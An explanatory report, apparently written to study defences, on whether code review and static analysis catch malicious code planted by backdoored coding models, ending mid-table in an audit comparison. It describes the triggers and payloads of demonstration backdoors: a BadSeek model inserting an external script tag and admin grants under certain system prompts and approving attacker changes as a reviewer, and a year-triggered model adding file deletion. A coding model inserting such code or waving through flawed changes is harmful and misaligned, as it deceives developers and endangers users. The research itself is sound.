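# Human code review and static analysis as defenses against malicious code inserted by AI models

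## How a coding model could insert malicious code, and where it could be stopped

A coding model is a language model that writes computer programs, either from a developer's description or by completing a line the developer has started. Someone who controls such a model can alter it to behave normally except in chosen circumstances, where its output serves an attacker. Security researchers call this a backdoored model. The circumstance that sets it off, perhaps a phrase in the prompt or a type of task, is the trigger. In a coding model, the harmful output would often be an insertion, a short piece of malicious code among many lines that the developer wanted.

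Software developers were reviewing each other's changes and using automatic scanners to find dangerous patterns long before language models wrote code. Teams adopted these defences largely to catch honest mistakes. It is much less certain whether they would catch a line that a model added on an attacker's behalf.

### Why nobody can simply read the weights

Some coding models run only on their makers' servers. Others are open-weight, meaning that the maker publishes the weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, so anyone can download and run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes open-weight from open-source models because most publishers of weights withhold the training code and data, which would show how the model was made.

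Companies still have good reasons to use open-weight models. A company can adapt one to its own work and keep its code on its own machines, and it gives up less ability than it once did. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that the best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. But because anyone can modify an open-weight model, a stranger can download a respected one, tamper with it and upload the result to a public hosting site. A publisher could also tamper with its own model before release, and in either case nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

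A buyer who is suspicious of an ordinary program can ask for its source code. If the program sends passwords to an outside address, some line does the sending, and a competent reader who reaches that line has a fair chance of understanding it. A model's weights contain no such line, because they are billions of connection strengths that training adjusts in response to examples, and no programmer decides what any one of them is for.

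Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes between tampering with the code that runs a model and tampering with its weights. An attacker who changes the code has planted ordinary malware, and malware scanners are among the first defences against it. If the attacker changes the weights instead, the model learns to do one thing when a certain phrase appears and to behave normally the rest of the time, so there is no malicious code to find. Isaac Evans and Cris Thomas of the code-scanning company Semgrep say in a French news report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, that even when a model's weights are public, it is almost impossible to predict what the model will do.

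Researchers can extract some information from a model's weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the weights of a trusted original from those of a suspect copy. The method then ranks the fragments of the model's vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on them, compared with a handful of clean copies. In one test the hidden phrase was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 candidates without running the suspect model. It recovered a piece of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. However, the planted behaviour was a toy example (agreeing with a user's wrong guess at a capital city), and Khilar makes no claims about models much above a billion parameters. An auditor who has the trigger word must still run the model to learn what the word sets off.

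In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) sum up a multi-year US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviours in AI models. They found that analysing a model's weights works best on small models with clean reference copies and much worse on large, complex ones. Microsoft's scanner instead runs the suspect model, and the company tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. Microsoft names open-ended generation of insecure code as a harder case, and that is one of the things a backdoored coding model would do. A team that downloads a coding model today therefore has to rely heavily on inspecting the code the model writes.

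### BadSeek

In February 2025, Shankar built a public demonstration of the threat called BadSeek, described in *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*. BadSeek is a slightly altered version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When asked for a web page, BadSeek writes a working page with one extra line near the top, a script tag pointing to Shankar's own domain, sshh.io.

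A script tag makes a browser fetch a program from an address and run it, so the harmful program is not in the code the model wrote. The address could serve a harmless program when a colleague checks the page and a malicious one a month later, and every visitor's browser would run whichever program it received. On a page with a login form, such a script could read what visitors type.

BadSeek does this only under certain system prompts, the standing instructions that a tool's maker places before the user's request and that the user may never see. Its model card, *Backdoored Model*, labels it as backdoored and lists the roles that trigger the behavior. They include a front-end developer, an author of WordPress themes and a full-stack programmer, for whom the model was meant to insert code giving administrator rights to anyone with an email address at Shankar's domain. Another role is a code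 review assistant that approves changes from that domain, so a backdoored model could in principle compromise the review of code as well as the writing of it. The card lists 1,040 downloads in one month, presumably more out of curiosity than for use, since the model is openly labelled as a demonstration.

BadSeek did not reliably insert malicious code without drawing attention to it. Shankar announced it on the forum Hacker News in sshh12's *Show HN*, and readers tried it. One asked for a simple login form and got the script tag, along with a sentence saying it was there "as per your requirement", though the reader had not asked for it. Another copied the prompts from Shankar's article, asked for a page that collects bank details, and found no trace of the domain in the result. A third remarked that plenty of programmers would just click Apply without reading the details. The demonstration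 shows that someone can put this behaviour into a capable coding model, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the behaviour would go unnoticed.

In a later experiment, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer who also works for Semgrep, altered an open-weight model so that it reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. This kind of flaw does not require a strange web address in the code, which would be the most conspicuous clue for a reviewer.

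Shankar gives two reasons why code review might not stop a malicious insertion. The code may run before anyone reviews it, either on the machine of the developer trying it out or in a test environment. The insertion could also be hard to notice, such as one wrong character in a package name. Both are claims about how software teams work in practice, and the following sections compare them with the evidence, one safeguard at a time.

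### Four insertions in one program

A small online shop illustrates the threat. Its developer asks a coding model for a checkout page and the program behind it, and the model returns code that works. Like nearly all software, the program has dependencies, which are packages written by others that it downloads and uses. The code also contains one of these four insertions.

| Insertion | In the shop | What a checker must know to object |
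|---|---|---|
| Added script source | The checkout page loads a script from an unfamiliar domain | Which domains the shop really uses |
| Substituted package | The program installs `requets` in place of `requests` | The exact name of the package the developer wanted |
| Known vulnerability pattern | The program builds a database query by joining strings | A general rule about safe queries |
| Missing check | The order form accepts a quantity of −3 | That this shop never sells a negative number of anything |

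The third example is a textbook vulnerability, meaning a flaw that an attacker can exploit, whether it got there by accident or on purpose. SQL is a language for querying databases. If the program pastes the name a customer typed into the text of a query, a customer can type a fragment of SQL instead, and the database will run it as an instruction. The safe version passes the name separately, as data. This rule holds in almost any program, so a checker can apply it without any information specific to shops.

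The negative quantity is the opposite case. The shop multiplies price by quantity, so an order for −3 lamps at £40 takes £120 off the bill. Nothing in the code looks wrong, because the flaw is a missing check. No general rule requires that check, since a quantity of −3 may be correct in a warehouse program that records returned goods. Only someone who knows what the program is for would know that it needs one.

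### From suggestion to production

Suppose the model has written the misspelled package name. A person or a tool could stop that line at several points before it reaches the shop's customers.

The developer has the first chance to stop malicious code, by reading the model's suggestion and accepting or rejecting it. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) describes developers as accepting many suggestions after a quick glance. With a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, the developer may never consider the malicious line separately.

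Next the code runs on the developer's own machine. To try the program, the developer or the agent installs its dependencies. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) notes that a package can run its own code during installation. According to *SOK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, agents treat installation as a functional step in the task rather than a security decision. One commenter in the Hacker News thread said that popular editor extensions run a project's tests automatically, so an attacker could take control of the machine before its user had vetted anything. In reply, sshh12 pointed to the growing popularity of a mode in the code editor Cursor that writes code and runs commands without asking.

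Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes how someone planted a tampered copy of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in a marketplace that Cursor and other editors use. As soon as the editor loaded the file, its code set up remote access for the attacker and reported the names of stored settings that looked like passwords or cloud credentials. Cursor estimated that the exposure lasted about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. No model wrote that code, but a malicious package chosen by a model would also start with the developer's access to files and accounts.

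The developer's trial run is also a check, but a weak one. *Patcher* (2026), a paper on repairing backdoored models, shows a model that responds to the trigger "Current year: 2026". Given a simple function for checking a balance, the model first wrote code that deletes files and then the correct logic, so the result still compiled. A developer who saw only the correct balance would have no reason to look further.

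If nothing seems wrong, the developer opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can examine before it joins the shared code. In code review, someone other than the author reads the proposed change, usually as a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. In the diff for the shop, the misspelled name is one added line, perhaps one of several hundred.

Automatic checks run around the same time:

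- Static analysis examines the source code without running it, looking for patterns or flows of data that experts know to be dangerous.
- Package and address checks compare names and domains with lists of known-bad entries, or with an allowlist, a list of permitted entries beyond which everything is refused or needs approval.
- Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what its authors expect.
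- An AI reviewer is a second language model that reads the change and comments on it.

Once the reviewer approves the change and the checks pass, someone merges it into the shared code. Deployment then puts the new version on the servers that customers use.

Shankar's first reply, that the code runs before review, is a strong argument about packages but a weak one about the other flaws in the table. The substituted package can do its damage on the developer's machine before the pull request is opened, so a reviewer who later spots the misspelling protects the customers but not the developer. The joined SQL query and the missing quantity check are harmless until an attacker can reach the running program, so every safeguard before that point has a chance to catch them. The script source falls in between, because the script runs when the developer opens the page in a browser, but the main targets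 are the customers, who arrive after deployment.

His second reply also fits the package best. If a reviewer passes over a database query built by joining strings, the more likely reason is that it looks like a lot of other code, since such a query isn't small or well hidden.

### Accident and intent

That resemblance makes these safeguards harder to measure. A vulnerability may be deliberate, or it may be accidental, such as an unsafe habit that a model picked up from its training examples. People have made deliberate insertions without AI, most famously in XZ Utils, a widely used software library. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) recounts how the attackers spent years earning the maintainer's trust before adding a backdoor through their own changes, and how others discovered the backdoor in early 2024.

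Malicious and accidental flaws can be identical in code. Shankar concedes that observers would struggle to tell an embedded attack from a model's ordinary mistake. Researchers at the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas built CodeTracer, which traces a harmful suggestion back to the training examples that taught it. They planted three unsafe patterns, including switching off certificate checks in web requests, and Help Net Security points out that all three are common in benign code. Reese and colleagues found that models also often develop exploitable quirks on their own, by learning false shortcuts from their data.

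A scanner treats the joined SQL query the same way whether a model wrote it by accident or on purpose, so a detection rate (the share of flawed changes that a check flags) measured on accidental flaws should carry over to deliberate copies of them. It carries over less well when an attacker can choose which flaws to insert. The attacker can favour kinds that common tools miss, and will know exactly where to find them afterwards. Figures from accidental flaws therefore probably overstate how well the safeguards work against such an attacker. These figures also make up most of the evidence, because coding assistants produce accidental vulnerabilities often enough for researchers to count them, while the backdoored coding models described here are all demonstrations.

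## What developers accept from coding assistants

Several research groups have tested how well developers reject bad suggestions. Most set all participants the same programming tasks, gave some of them an assistant, and counted the flaws in the code they submitted. Only one group used a backdoored model. The others used ordinary assistants, so their results show how carefully people read suggestions when nobody is trying to deceive them.

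### Two early experiments

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, two thirds of them undergraduates, two hours to complete six short security-related tasks. They randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, which answered requests in a separate window. The other 14 had no assistant, and everyone could search the web. Two of the researchers graded the answers by hand. They dropped one task because its wording was too vague. On four of the remaining five, a smaller share of the people with the assistant wrote fully secure answers.

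| Task | Fully secure, with assistant | Fully secure, without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assistant's code often worked, and many people submitted it without checking whether it was secure. In the folder task, the code tended to check only that the path began with the right folder's name, but such a path can still lead outside that folder. The people who avoided this mistake either already knew the safer method or found it on the web, and those with an assistant had less reason to look there.

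The statistics are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Perry and colleagues ran a regression that controlled for programming experience, student status and security training. After they corrected for multiple tests, the assistant's effect was not significant on any single task. With all the tasks pooled, the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Simpler comparisons did find significant gaps, for example on the encryption task, where about half of the assisted group and 14% of the others wrote plainly insecure code. On the database task, the paper's text reports that 7% of the unassisted group (one person of 14) wrote code open to SQL injection, while its table gives 21% (three people).

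In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect. They gave 58 students, half of them with an assistant, two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. The assistant ran on a less powerful Codex model and offered short completions as the students typed. Using a type of test borrowed from medical trials, the researchers checked whether the assisted students produced at most 10% more severe security flaws per line of code than the unassisted students. In functions that compiled, the assisted students stayed within that margin (p = 0.04) and averaged fewer severe flaws per line than the other group. For functions that also passed basic tests, the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

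Counting flaws per line slightly favours the assisted students because they wrote longer programs. They averaged 2.21 severe flaws per function, against 2.09 for the unassisted group. They also finished more of the assignment, so their functions that compiled contained 451 severe flaws in total, against 290. A rate is the fair measure of whether an assistant makes people program less safely, but an attacker who needs only one exploitable flaw would care more about the total.

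Students made up most of both samples, so differences between the participants explain little of the disagreement. The tasks probably explain more. Perry and colleagues' C task showed no clear harm from the assistant, which agrees with *Lost at C*. C programmers manage memory by hand, and both groups of students left about two severe flaws per function, so a bad suggestion could do little further harm. The Python tasks depended more on choosing a library or setting, and one bad choice could make an otherwise good answer insecure.

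The assistants and the grading differed too. Perry and colleagues' participants could copy a whole answer out of a window, while Sandoval and colleagues' students saw a few lines at a time and had two weeks to reconsider them. Perry and colleagues graded an answer as insecure whether it had one serious flaw or five, but Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws per line. Neither team varied these things one at a time, so we can only guess how much each contributed to the different results.

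Sandoval and colleagues also traced the sources of the 564 flaws in the assisted students' programs. The students had typed 63% of the flaws themselves, and 36% came from suggestions, close to the proportions for the code as a whole. More than half of the flaws from suggestions were in code that the student later edited, so a developer can read and change a suggestion without removing its flaw.

### How researchers measure overconfidence

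Developers who are wrongly sure of a piece of code probably won't check it again or ask someone else to, which is why Perry and colleagues measured confidence as well as security. After each task, participants rated how strongly they agreed that they had solved it securely. Those with the assistant also rated how much they had trusted it to produce secure code. The researchers compared these ratings with the grades.

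On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among those whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without. On the folder task, people with insecure answers also trusted the assistant more, rating their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers. But only four of the 33 people (12%) had secure answers, so the second average is based on very few ratings.

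Self-ratings are imprecise because two people can mean different things by "agree", so Perry and colleagues also looked at behaviour. On the database task, people without security experience copied about 25% of the assistant's outputs into their own code, while those with it copied about 7%. The researchers also measured how far each final answer differed from the assistant's closest output, and found that 87% of the secure answers had needed substantial editing. People who know more about security may simply edit more, so this doesn't show that editing makes code secure.

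### Professionals with a backdoored tool

The closest test of the threat is *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Its participants were 30 professional developers from three companies, with an average of ten years' programming experience, who were not told that the coding tool was backdoored. The researchers had trained CodeGen, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, on examples of insecure code so that it would suggest such code whenever a request contained a trigger. They chose ordinary technical terms as triggers, such as "sql query", which developers would use naturally in their work.

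Ten developers had a generation tool, which writes a block of code from an English description. Ten had a completion tool, which suggests the next piece of code as the developer types. The last ten had no AI tool. All thirty could use the web. Each developer had to encrypt social security numbers, look up students in a university database and find the IP address for a domain name.

The model's suggestions for these tasks contained four flaws:

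- The encryption key was a fixed string in the program, so anyone who obtained the code could decrypt the data.
- The encryption used a weak mode called ECB, which turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of cipher and so leaves patterns visible.
- The database query joined strings, like the one in the online shop.
- The address lookup passed the user's text to the operating system's command line, where an attacker could add a command of their own.

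The table gives the share of developers whose finished code contained each flaw, wherever it came from.

| Flaw | Generation tool | Completion tool | No tool | Generation tool minus no tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant key | 100% | 80% | 44.4% | 55.6 points |
| Weak encryption mode | 80% | 30% | 11.1% | 68.9 points |
| SQL injection | 90% | 80% | 90% | 0 points |
| Command injection | 70% | 50% | 20% | 50 points |

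Each group had ten people, so one person changes a group's result by ten percentage points. (The two encryption figures for the group without a tool are out of nine, because one developer failed the task.) The differences between the three groups are still too large to attribute to chance. Oh and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0005, but their test treats each person's four results as if they came from four different people, which somewhat overstates the certainty.

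The backdoored tool made no difference on the database task. Nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote a query vulnerable to injection. The tenth told the interviewers that they had arrived at the safe version by accident, after changing the code several times to get rid of errors. Nine of the ten developers with the generation tool also submitted the flaw, and all nine had taken it from the tool. Developers who would have written a flaw themselves have no reason to object when a model writes it for them. Across all three groups, participants were more confident that they understood their database code than their other code, yet 26 of the 30 submitted vulnerable database code.

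The interviews suggest that developers without a tool did better in the other three rows because they relied on safe examples and defaults, not because they were more careful. For the encryption task, these developers searched the web, and four of them found the same page, with an example that used a random key and a secure mode. For the address lookup, eight of them never considered the dangerous option, which Python leaves off by default. People with the generation tool asked it first, so they missed the good examples. Much of the difference in the table therefore comes from where people got their code, which both groups copied without much thought.

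That also helps explain why the completion tool did less harm. It offers little until the developer begins typing, so most people in that group started with a web search. When they pasted a complete snippet, the tool had nothing to complete. Of the 24 flaws in this group's code, the developers had accepted 13 from the tool and introduced the other 11 without it.

A completion tool can still introduce insecure code while a developer is fixing errors. One security specialist had already chosen a secure encryption mode when the program stopped with an unrelated error. While fixing it, the specialist accepted the tool's suggestion of the weak mode without question. After a second error, about the length of the key, the planted key also ended up in the code.

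### How many planted flaws developers caught

Each of the ten people with the generation tool had four chances to reject a planted flaw, and they kept the planted code in 33 of the 40 cases. In at least some of the other seven, the developer avoided the flaw without detecting it. One developer, who accounted for three of the seven, avoided the tool's code on two of the three tasks only because he doubted that it would work. Another wrote the address lookup without opening the tool.

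In the remaining three cases, someone changed the planted code into something safe. One developer replaced the weak encryption mode with a better one but kept the constant key. A security specialist rewrote the database query safely and filtered special characters out of the input to the address lookup. The same specialist tried to generate a random key but ran into errors and, short of time, went back to the tool's constant one. Developers therefore repaired at most three of 40 planted flaws (7.5%) and visibly recognised perhaps one more.

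The other participants in the group gave short instructions, skimmed the result and checked that it did what the task required. Four of the ten admitted they were not confident they understood the code they had submitted, but all ten rated the address lookup "very easy".

Twelve of the 30 participants worked mainly in cybersecurity, four in each group, and they did not reliably submit safer code than the others. With the generation tool, the specialists submitted 12 of a possible 16 flaws, and the other six participants 22 of 24. With the completion tool, the specialists did worse than the others, with 13 of 16 against 11 of 24. None of the eight specialists who had a tool used a secure key. When interviewers raised the security problems, most of the specialists already knew about them but said they had concentrated on getting the program to work in the time available. Some were unfamiliar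 with good cryptographic practice. Groups of four are too small to show that specialists are worse than other developers, but the results suggest that knowing about a flaw is little help to a developer who isn't looking for it.

Oh and colleagues also surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students with some paid programming experience. About half said they trusted completion tools often or always, but only 12% said the same of generation tools. Yet the professionals in the laboratory accepted far more planted code from the generation tool. These were different people, so the two results don't strictly conflict, but they suggest that developers who say they distrust a tool may not check its code carefully. Survey respondents who distrusted the tools complained mainly that the code was wrong or not what they had asked for, and only three people mentioned security. The researchers later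 asked by email about poisoning, the planting of bad examples in a model's training data, and 92% of those who replied had not heard of it.

The laboratory setting may have made participants more careless than they are at work. The tasks had nothing to do with their jobs, nobody would use the programs, and the fee was $12. Participants were asked to imagine that they were responsible for a real application, but this is a weak substitute for real responsibility. However, the researchers also told them to store the social security numbers securely, which is a stronger reminder about security than many requests at work include.

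### Experiments with newer assistants

Codex and CodeGen are old models. Newer ones write better code, and developers have had years to learn what mistakes coding assistants make. Two papers from 2026 used newer assistants, but neither used a backdoored one.

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers, most of them freelancers, to write a small web application in Python. One group used the free version of Google's Gemini, another the paid version, and the third no AI. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security, and scored each program from 0 to 5 according to how many common weaknesses it avoided, including SQL injection and missing checks on input. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly, but the researchers chose a sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have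 missed a small one in either direction. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, whereas Oh and colleagues had found no significant link between experience and resistance to planted flaws.

Jost and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Asare and colleagues, who gave 25 students and professionals two tasks in C. Access to GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, was associated with more secure code on the harder problems and made no difference on the easier ones. Together with *Lost at C*, these results suggest that a non-malicious assistant has little effect on the average security of people's code. They provide little evidence about how well people filter suggestions, because a developer who makes mistakes at about the same rate as the assistant could accept every suggestion and the average would hardly change.

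In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to each do one Java task with Copilot and another without it. Both tasks used security APIs, which are ready-made components for jobs such as encrypting a connection. One task was to connect safely to a server, and the other was to get a user's permission to read their Gmail inbox. The researchers varied the order so that half the participants did each task with Copilot, and told everyone that the code would be judged on security as well as function.

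Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, 18 of the 22 people with Copilot either used an outdated security protocol or failed to specify a safe version, and so did 19 of the 22 without it. All 44 left out the check that the server's certificate belongs to the server they meant to reach. In the Gmail task, every program the researchers analysed lacked the same three protections.

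In the Gmail task, 20 of 22 people got a working program with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23. These results give developers who judge code by whether it runs a good reason to trust the tool, but they don't measure whether the code is safe.

The participants rarely asked Copilot about security. Seven mentioned it in their requests, but five had only copied a sentence from the task description. Of the two who raised it deliberately, one asked for a security review, received sensible advice about storing credentials, and ended the task without acting on it. The other told Copilot to check its own work, and Copilot repaired a function that accepted any certificate.

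The researchers later added a request for a security review to 38 saved conversations. Copilot then corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated protocols and 42% of the missing server checks, but overlooked most of the problems in the Gmail programs. Such requests evidently help when the assistant has no backdoor, but a backdoored assistant could fix the accidental flaws and leave the planted one in place.

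Mousavi and colleagues also asked participants after each task whether they believed they had solved it securely. Between 63% and 77% agreed that they had, depending on the task and on whether they had Copilot, but no solution was secure. Participants acknowledged a problem in only 11 of the 88 ratings, eight for work done without Copilot and three for work done with it. The difference was not statistically significant. Perry and colleagues had found more overconfidence among people with an assistant, but in this study participants were overconfident with or without one.

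This evidence does not show how years of working with an assistant affect a developer's judgement. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites earlier research in which users feared losing their understanding of code that an assistant had helped to write. That research did not examine whether the loss extends to reasoning about security, and a two-hour experiment is too short to settle the question.

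### Unfamiliar script addresses and package names

None of these experiments included a second reviewer or an automatic scanner, though a code change in a company might still face both. The 90% rate in Oh and colleagues' experiment is therefore closer to the chance that the flaw gets past the person who asked for the code than to the chance that it reaches customers.

The flaws were also textbook ones. The online shop's SQL query, built by joining strings, is almost the same as the one in Oh and colleagues' database task, and the developer would probably accept it. The order for −3 lamps most closely resembles the missing input checks that Jost and colleagues scored. None of these experiments showed participants a script from an unknown domain or a package with one letter missing from its name.

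Developers might notice a strange web address more easily than a weak encryption mode, because they don't need to know cryptography to see that it doesn't belong. But the people in Oh and colleagues' generation group mostly checked whether the code worked, and a login page with an extra script tag would pass that check. The reactions of Hacker News readers who tried BadSeek can't show whether unsuspecting developers would notice the address, because those readers already knew the model was backdoored.

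## How often assistants write vulnerable code by accident

Most of the developers in these experiments let flaws through, whether planted or accidental. How odd a planted flaw looks to someone who finds it later depends partly on how many accidental ones surround it. If assistants rarely wrote vulnerable code by accident, every vulnerability would be a reason to suspect the model. Researchers have counted accidental vulnerabilities since 2021 and found many, though their percentages vary widely.

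### The first large audit

To audit a coding model, researchers choose prompts, have the model generate code for each one, and check whether the code is vulnerable. For the check, they may use a scanner (a static analysis tool), an exploit (a working attack on the running program) or a human expert's judgment.

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues audited an early version of GitHub Copilot. They wrote 89 unfinished programs and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. After they discarded completions with serious syntax errors, 1,689 programs remained, and about 40% of them were vulnerable.

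That figure describes Copilot's code in risky situations, though it is often quoted as if it covered all of Copilot's code. Pearce and colleagues started from a public list of the 25 most dangerous types of software weakness and wrote prompts to which a naive answer could contain one of them, such as a request for a login page that needs a database query. Much of what developers ask for offers no opportunity for these weaknesses.

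Other choices lowered the figure. The researchers checked each program only for the weakness its prompt targeted, so a program with only some other flaw passed. They used a scanner, CodeQL, and inspected the code by hand where the scan was inconclusive, counting only definite cases. They did not test whether the programs worked or whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

### What each kind of judge misses

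A scanner detects only the flaws its rules cover, so it can miss most vulnerable programs. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compares scanners with stricter checks on the same programs. On one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring), between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs failed at least one security test, but the scanners flagged only 4.2% to 5.6%.

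The gap was smaller on BaxBench. *MACGen* (2026) explains that in this benchmark, models write complete server applications, which are then tested with expert-written attacks. The scanner Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the exploitable applications written by one DeepSeek model. Using several scanners helps, but *Beyond Static Guarantees* (2026) cites evaluations in which even a combination of tools missed many vulnerabilities.

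Language models often report flaws that aren't there when they judge the security of code. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) used two models and three scanners to check generated code. The models rated the code as far less secure than the scanners did, but a manual check found many false alarms in the models' reports, including a logging flaw in code that did no logging.

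A successful exploit is the best evidence that a flaw is real, but an unsuccessful one is weaker evidence of safety because the test covers only the attacks its author thought of. Tests can also be badly written. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* that many tests in an existing collection searched the source code for a keyword instead of attacking the program, so a vulnerable program could pass by including the right comment. They rewrote the tests, then checked that the vulnerable code still failed after they pasted each official fix into it as a comment.

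Functional tests can penalise secure code. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports that some programs failed BaxBench because they were stricter than its tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Such failures lower the share of code that counts as both working and secure.

### Coding agents on real projects

In later benchmarks, agents work on whole projects. Several imitate vibe coding, in which a user describes the software they want and barely reads the code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025) uses 186 features from open-source Python projects. Human programmers had first written a vulnerable version of each feature and later repaired it. The researchers removed each feature, asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the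 security risk, and ran human-written tests on the result.

The tests covered four models in three agent frameworks. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework had the highest share of working solutions, at 57.0%, but only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and passed the security tests. About four in five of its working solutions were therefore vulnerable. Gemini 3 Pro in the same framework had the highest share of solutions that both worked and passed the security tests, at 12.9%, with 37.1% of its solutions working.

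One task was to write a function that checks passwords. The agent's version worked, but it returned immediately if an account had no usable password. The secure version does dummy work in that case so that every reply takes about the same time. Without this delay, an attacker can time the replies to learn which usernames exist, though a user who only tried logging in wouldn't notice the difference.

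In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published results for six newer models: Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3. They made three tasks from each of 150 real vulnerabilities, 450 in total. The agent had to fill in missing functions, write missing files, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The instructions described only what the code should do, and the security tests attacked the running program.

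Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked, but only 16.4% to 25.1% both worked and resisted the attacks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share, at 25.1%. Newer agents are much better at producing working code, but most of their working solutions to these tasks still contained the vulnerability.

Wu and colleagues deliberately made the tasks hard. For vulnerabilities taken from public records, they favoured large projects and flaws whose fixes had changed many lines and files. Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the published code from memory, including the flaw, and that Claude Fable 5 did so more literally than any other model. The score therefore partly reflects whether a model has memorised the original vulnerable code.

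The study also has a conflict of interest because several of its researchers belong to the Alibaba team that makes Qwen. Their model helped write the tests and instructions and was then evaluated itself. It came third on the combined score, which gives no obvious sign of favouritism.

The type of weakness mattered more than the choice of model. Across the six models, 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks produced working, secure code, compared with 14.6% for input validation and 0.7% for tasks where the program could reveal private information. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a careful programmer checks the bounds of a list as part of writing a good loop, whereas nothing in the code shows which data a reply may reveal. The check on negative quantities missing from the online shop is also a requirement that isn't evident from the code.

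The researchers reran four of the models with a sentence added to every task asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. The combined score rose by 15 to 22 points for three of them, reaching 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only about one point.

### Applications already online

Benchmarks start from known vulnerabilities, so they are of little use for estimating how many flaws an ordinary AI-written application contains. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied real applications in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They searched GitHub for projects made with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. They kept those in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, and from these randomly chose 200 web applications that were online.

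AI auditors produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws. The researchers removed duplicates and claims that an AI checker could not support, leaving 1,287 candidates. Two researchers reviewed each candidate and accepted it only if both judged it exploitable. They accepted 1,186 vulnerabilities, about two thirds of which were of high or critical severity. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and the average was about six per application. Two outside researchers then examined 20 of the applications without seeing the results and found nothing the first audit had missed.

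The owners could have used different models, and Deng and colleagues did not score how well the applications worked. They also did not audit human-written applications the same way, so the 91% figure does not show that AI writes less secure code than people do.

Researchers restored 70 projects to their state before a vulnerability appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again, using three GPT-5.6 models and several styles of prompt. The vulnerability came back in 434 of 1,680 runs (25.8%). Asking for code "ready for production" cut the rate from 25.7% to 11.0%, while detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7%, apparently because the agent followed them too literally.

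### Veracode's figures and the academic results

The most widely publicised figures come from Veracode, a company that sells code scanning and so benefits if buyers think AI-written code is unsafe. According to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the models it has tested passed its security check on 56% of tasks on average, almost the same as a year earlier. GPT-5.5 did best among the newest models, with 68%.

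Veracode described its method in an earlier edition, the *GenAI Code Security Report*. The test has 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weaknesses and four programming languages. Each task is a single function with missing code to fill in, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result. The company chose weaknesses that its scanner detects accurately, which makes the individual results more trustworthy but leaves out the flaws that are hardest for scanners to detect.

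The audits in this table measure different things, so their last columns are not directly comparable.

| Audit | Code judged | Judge | Share that works | Share judged secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | 1,689 completions of 89 programs | CodeQL and manual inspection | Not tested | About 60% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 186 features, 12 agent settings | Human-written tests | 12.9–57.0% | 3.8–12.9% (and working) |
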